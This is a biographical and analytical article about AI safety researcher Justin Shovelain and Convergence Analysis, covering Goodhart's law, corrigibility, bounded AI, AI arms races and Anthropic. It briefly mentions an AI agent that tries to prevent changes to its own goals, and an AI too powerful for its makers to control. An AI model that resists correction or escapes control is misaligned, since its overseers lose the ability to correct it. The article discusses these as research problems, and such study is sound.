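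A reader named Chi found the exchange morbid and asked the two to consider removing it. Sean offered to delete his comments, but after others objected strongly, he kept them and softened the tone. One defender, Habryka, argued that public bets hold people accountable for their forecasts. Another reader, Greg, replied that people learn very little from a single bet, especially when forecasting sites such as Metaculus already had many predictions about the outbreak. Greg seems right about how little information the bet provided, though this doesn't affect Shovelain's hope of getting people to think. The bet had limited success at that in the thread itself, where commenters discussed the ethics of betting far more than his model.

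### Testing and tracing

Shovelain wrote about the pandemic again in April, according to his LessWrong profile. On 9 April he posted a collection of ideas for reducing the direct harm from the virus, with an emphasis on unusual ones, and a separate question about models for assessing the impact of testing and contact tracing. On 17 April he advertised an opportunity to help with such modelling to inform the UK government. The ideas drew twelve comments, the question three and the call for help two. The modelling has no known results, and there is no sign that the government used it. In October he posted a model for evaluating expertise, then nothing more on LessWrong until April 2022.

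## AI safety work since 2022 and his present role

Starting in 2021, Shovelain and Kristoffersson turned their collaboration into an institute with a salaried staff. Convergence Analysis announced the institute in March 2024 with a team of ten, whose fields ranged from hardware to philosophy. Its 2024 budget was $950,000, mostly for salaries, compared with spending of about $60,000 in 2021.

The institute opened with three programs. One studied scenarios for how AI might develop, another analyzed specific proposals for regulating it, and the third informed the public through books and a podcast.

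Scenario research was the closest to the strategy research of 2019 and 2020. The staff planned to identify the main ways in which possible futures differ, combine these into scenarios, and recommend the strategies that best reduce existential risk "across all plausible scenarios". This differs slightly from the 2020 rule, which was to compare strategies by expected value. For example, one strategy might be worth 10 if AI develops slowly and −4 if it develops quickly, while another is worth 4 either way. If slow development has an 80% chance, the first strategy has the higher expected value (7.2 compared with 4), but only the second does well in both scenarios.

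Convergence started with scenarios in which AI transforms society within 15 years. Shovelain had a rule of his own for deciding how much attention each possible date deserves. In a LessWrong comment, Shovelain proposed weighting each year *t* by

P(AGI in year t) × D(t),

where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and D(t) is the difference one can make to its safety if it arrives that year. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in one year and a 10% chance in a much later one, but five times as much can be done about the later one, then the later year deserves two and a half times the weight. He called this a first approximation, partly because work aimed at one year usually helps in nearby years too. By this rule, short timelines alone don't justify concentrating on the near future. One also has to believe that there is still time to make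 a difference.

### What Convergence reported for 2024

In its review of 2024, published in March 2025, Convergence Analysis reported that its nine-person team had written 20 articles. It also hosted Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston where 25 economists, forecasters and policy experts examined the economic effects of three AI scenarios.

Convergence's boldest claims were about regulation. It wrote that its advice to the US Bureau of Industry and Security "directly informed" a proposed rule requiring developers of powerful AI models to report on them. Elsewhere in the review, it made the weaker claim that it had "consulted on" the rule. The bureau published the proposal in September 2024, and Convergence's main report on the subject, about national registries of AI models, came out in October. The report came too late to shape the proposal, unless Convergence's staff had shared their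 findings earlier, but it could have influenced a final version.

Convergence also said that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had adopted specific language from its recommendations. The code was still a draft at the time, and the review doesn't quote the language. The third effort was a proposal for registering AI chips, which Convergence worked on with researchers from RAND and two other think tanks. It reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024, and the committee shelved it. Convergence's openness about this failure makes the rest of the review somewhat more believable.

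The 2024 work is partial evidence against the view of Max, the commenter who in 2019 saw little room for strategy research without data or tactics. Some of it is strategy in the 2019 sense, such as a paper comparing three ways the world could become safe from AI: an international moratorium, oversight by a single powerful AI system, or faster development of defensive technology. But the work most likely to have had influence, on registries for chips and models, is closer to what Rozendal and colleagues called tactics.

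Shovelain's share in that year's work is hard to determine. His LessWrong profile lists no posts between December 2023 and February 2025, and colleagues such as Corin Katzke, Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon posted much of Convergence's research on the site.

Convergence was short of money by the time the review appeared. It had raised about $800,000 in 2024, including $280,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work on the concentration of power. It expected its funds to run out in June 2025 and asked for $440,000 to operate until the end of the year. LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page lists an April 2025 post by Cheng on how an economy might share wealth after AGI, and Shovelain's latest post followed in May. No dated activity from 2026 has been found.

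Convergence Analysis also offers fiscal sponsorship, according to an undated notice. It receives and administers money for projects that have no charity of their own. Its past and present clients include Modeling Cooperation, which explains why Convergence was to receive Jaan Tallinn's 2020 grant to that project.

### His title and advisory work

Shovelain describes himself as "co founder of and researcher at" Convergence. In other accounts he is its chief strategist, or its chairman and senior strategist. He may have held all of these positions at different times, but his own description is the safest to use.

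He has also advised investors and companies. Convergence Analysis says he and Kristoffersson advised Lionheart Ventures, a venture capital firm, at some point during their collaboration from 2017 to 2021, but gives neither a formal title there. Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures Portfolio*, a copy of the firm's own page from March 2026, lists the AI company Anthropic as a current investment. The investment is undated, so it may have come after the advice.

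As far as the Foresight Institute's pages show, Shovelain holds no office at the nonprofit, which promotes emerging technologies. Its page *Brandon Goldman* lists Goldman, a partner at Lionheart, as treasurer, and its page *Directors and Advisors* has a biography of Goldman but none of Shovelain.

### Goodhart's law

Shovelain's most sustained technical interest since 2022 has been Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once people optimize it. In late 2019 he heard a talk at the EA Hotel, a residence in England for people doing effective altruist work. The talk covered the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four types of such failures. Shovelain thought causal diagrams would express parts of the taxonomy more clearly, though he found the relationship between the diagrams and the taxonomy complex.

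He wrote the idea up in April 2022, prompted by Good Heart Week, a LessWrong event whose name was a pun on Goodhart's law. He published *How Money Fails to Track Value* on 2 April and *Goodhart's Law Causal Diagrams*, written with Jeremy Gillen, on 11 April. He returned to the subject in March 2025 with *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The three terms in the title refer to the parts of a causal model: which things affect which, how strongly, and how much is left to chance.

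A school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics, and judges itself by their test scores, shows how each ingredient can cause trouble. Suppose that

score = understanding + test technique + luck.

In a diagram, an arrow runs from each of the three to the score, and no arrow runs from the score back to understanding. An hour of teaching adds 1 point of understanding, while an hour of drilling on old tests adds 3 points of technique. A school that has ten hours and cares only about scores will drill. This raises the average score by 30 points and leaves understanding unchanged, whereas ten hours of teaching would have raised both by 10. The problem comes from the structure, in which one path to a higher score bypasses understanding. If the school used new kinds of questions every year, drilling would do little to raise scores.

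Now suppose that drilling also affects understanding. A little practice helps, but too much crowds out everything else, so *x* hours change understanding by x − x²/10. Five hours add 2.5 points, ten hours add nothing, and twenty hours cut 20 points. The score changes by 4x − x²/10, which peaks at twenty hours, so a school that maximizes the score will drill for that long and gain 40 points on the test while its pupils understand much less. In this version, the shape of the function causes the problem. Scores and understanding both rise for the first five hours, so a cautious trial would not have revealed it.

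Luck causes a different problem, even if nobody drills. If understanding and luck are independent and follow equally wide bell curves, a pupil who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points above average in understanding. A school that picks its best scorers for a competition will therefore be disappointed. A longer test would fix this by making luck matter less, but better teaching wouldn't.

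The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. But choosing a remedy requires knowing the causal model, and people often rely on a crude measure because they don't understand what produces the thing they want.

### Changing an AI's goals, and the posts of 2023

In May 2022 Shovelain and Joar Skalse published *Updating Utility Functions*, which Shovelain later described as making "some progress on a soft form of corrigibility". Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and is close to a problem he left open in 2009, that of an agent that tries to prevent changes to its own goals.

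He wrote four posts with McKernon between April and July 2023. *Keep humans in the loop* covers the positions from which people can oversee an automated system. *Improving the safety of AI evals* is about the tests that developers use to look for dangerous abilities. *Aligning AI by optimizing for "wisdom"* proposes wisdom as a quality to aim for in AI. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* is about whether learning how AI models work inside improves their safety more than their capabilities. Goodhart's law is a problem for at least two of these projects, since a developer could optimize a test result or a rating of wisdom until it is no longer a useful measure.

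The tradeoff in the interpretability post applies to a lot of safety research. In an exchange with Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong contributor who was writing about such dual-use research, Shovelain recommended judging a project by how much safety and capabilities work would remain after it, rather than by the common shortcut of taking the ratio of its safety contribution to its capabilities contribution. Suppose safe AI needs 100 more units of safety research, and dangerous AI needs 50 more units of capabilities research. A project that contributes 3 units to safety and 2 to capabilities looks good by the simple ratio, but it leaves 97 and 48, so slightly more safety work remains for each unit of capabilities work than before.

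Steiner replied that ratios summarized what he decided about research but not his reasoning. He preferred a "tech tree", a chart of which discoveries make which others possible. Shovelain answered that some underlying causal structure determines the ratios, and that a tech tree can capture part of it. They don't seem to have disagreed about much, but Steiner's version is easier to use because a researcher can often say what a particular result would make possible, while nobody knows how many units of safety research remain.

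### Bounded AI

Mateusz Bagiński wrote *Bounded AI might be viable*, from March 2025, and had most of the ideas, which Shovelain helped him think through. Bagiński wanted to know what options would be left if the world seemed unlikely to pause or greatly slow AI development, and researchers seemed equally unlikely to learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe.

To find one, he borrowed a description of the problem from Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher. Shimi described alignment as hard because it has to deal with optimization that is "unbounded", meaning that nobody knows how large its effects on the world will be, and "atomic", meaning that nobody can interrupt it. Removing either property should make the problem easier. If people can interrupt an AI, they can correct its mistakes as they notice them. If its effects have a known limit, they can decide beforehand whether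 they could accept its worst possible mistake.

Bounding limits the AI's impact, so its goals can remain somewhat wrong. In the second version of the school example, test scores are a bad target for a school free to drill for twenty hours, but pursuing them would do no harm if the school were limited to five. Bounding requires people to know roughly where the harm begins and to make sure the limit holds, but they don't need a perfect measure of understanding.

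Both of these are harder for AI than for a school. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so they may set the limit in the wrong place. Systems that are harmless separately could also be dangerous when connected. And a limit on one company's AI doesn't limit its competitors' AI.

The last problem came up indirectly in the comments. A reader discussed attempts to write utility functions that wouldn't break when an AI optimized them very hard, and said that an AI would need a fairly large amount of optimization to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that decisively improves humanity's position, for example by preventing anyone from building dangerous AI. If the reader was right, an AI weak enough to be safe might be too weak to protect the world from stronger ones. The reader also mentioned the less ambitious approach of training an AI to accept correction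 and hoping that its optimization isn't powerful enough to undo the training. Bounding would make that hope more reasonable. Shovelain pointed to his work with Skalse, which addresses correction but not the worry about pivotal acts.

Bounded AI therefore seems most promising as a way to get scientific and economic benefits without building something uncontrollable. To be a complete strategy, it also needs to give everyone else a reason to accept limits, but Bagiński began by assuming that a general slowdown was unlikely.

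### Arms races

One obstacle to such limits is the belief that the United States must build the most powerful AI before its rivals do. Advocates of racing usually argue that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. They also argue that somebody is going to build it and that the world would be better off if the United States did so than if China did, so the government should support a large national project to get there first.

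In May 2025 Shovelain and his co-authors answered this argument in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. They called the system that racing advocates want "DSA-AI", short for decisive strategic advantage AI. They wanted a separate term because the promise of total victory distinguishes this race from earlier ones. Nobody expects nuclear or biological weapons to guarantee complete world domination.

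In the paper, Shovelain and his co-authors questioned the claim that the world would be better off if the United States won. They suggested that the claim implicitly treats one country's values as superior to everyone else's, or else ignores what would be good for other countries. The amount of power at stake strengthens the objection. A country with somewhat better values might deserve somewhat more influence, but it doesn't follow that any country should have power that nobody else can check. Shovelain and Aird had argued in 2020 that more power is good only for actors who are both benevolent and well informed, and DSA-AI would bring an extreme increase in power.

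Racing advocates can reply that they need only believe American domination would be less bad than the alternative, not that American values are superior in general. This weaker claim is much easier to defend if someone is bound to dominate.

According to Convergence Analysis's summary, *The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper by Katzke and other colleagues at Convergence, argues that the assumptions behind the race also imply that it is extremely dangerous. The race could be dangerous because a rival that believes DSA-AI would leave it at America's mercy has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. An AI that could defeat every other government might also be too powerful for its makers to control.

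If, for illustration, a racing country has a 60% chance of finishing first, a 70% chance of controlling what it builds, and an 80% chance of then using it well, its chance of achieving all three is about 34%. Those odds are poor compared with an agreement that holds, but may be acceptable compared with certain defeat. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether countries could reach an agreement and verify that others were keeping it. Convergence considered cooperation achievable, but someone who doubts this could accept most of the objections to racing and still want to race.

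*The Manhattan Trap* attracted eleven comments on LessWrong. Shovelain's paper attracted none, so its arguments have had no public test there.

### His comments on Anthropic

Shovelain has applied similar reasoning to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. Agreeing with another LessWrong user, he wrote that the safety Anthropic adds, compared with a world without the company, "probably doesn't offset Anthropic's contribution to the AI race". He posted the comment, which has no visible replies, by November 2025 and probably after August 2024, because he cites a Convergence report from that month in a comment that appears to be older.

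He reasoned that the possible futures in which Anthropic makes the race worse outnumber those in which its advantage in safety over companies like OpenAI and DeepMind proves critical. He said that he had weighted these futures by probability and by how much was at stake, but gave no figures. The weighting matters a great deal because Anthropic's existence would be well worth it if the company did slight harm in nine futures out of ten and prevented extinction in the tenth. A defender could also argue that Anthropic's competitors would have raced almost as fast without it, in which case there is little harm to offset. Shovelain's conclusion may be right, but he didn't say how much faster he thought the race had become.

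He had earlier listed changes he would like to see at Anthropic. He thought the company could put 30% of its funds into safety research if it presented this well, and that investors would hardly notice amid the froth of venture capital. That seems optimistic, since a company that gave up 30% of its funds would have to raise about 43% more to have the same amount left for everything else. He also thought Anthropic was fairly free to promote public concern about unaligned AI.

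More generally, he wanted AI companies to decide in advance how they would respond to certain events. If a company became enormously profitable, a "windfall clause" could require it to share the gains. If its values drifted, it could replace its board and chief executive or put an ethics board in charge. If dangerous AGI became possible before anyone knew how to make it safe, it could shut down or switch to less capable products. Shovelain said he had used this list when advising startups on AI safety. Startups are probably the right audience, since a young company can still write such rules into its charter and choose investors who accept them. At a company the size of Anthropic, the people who would have to agree to a shutdown clause already have a lot to lose from it.
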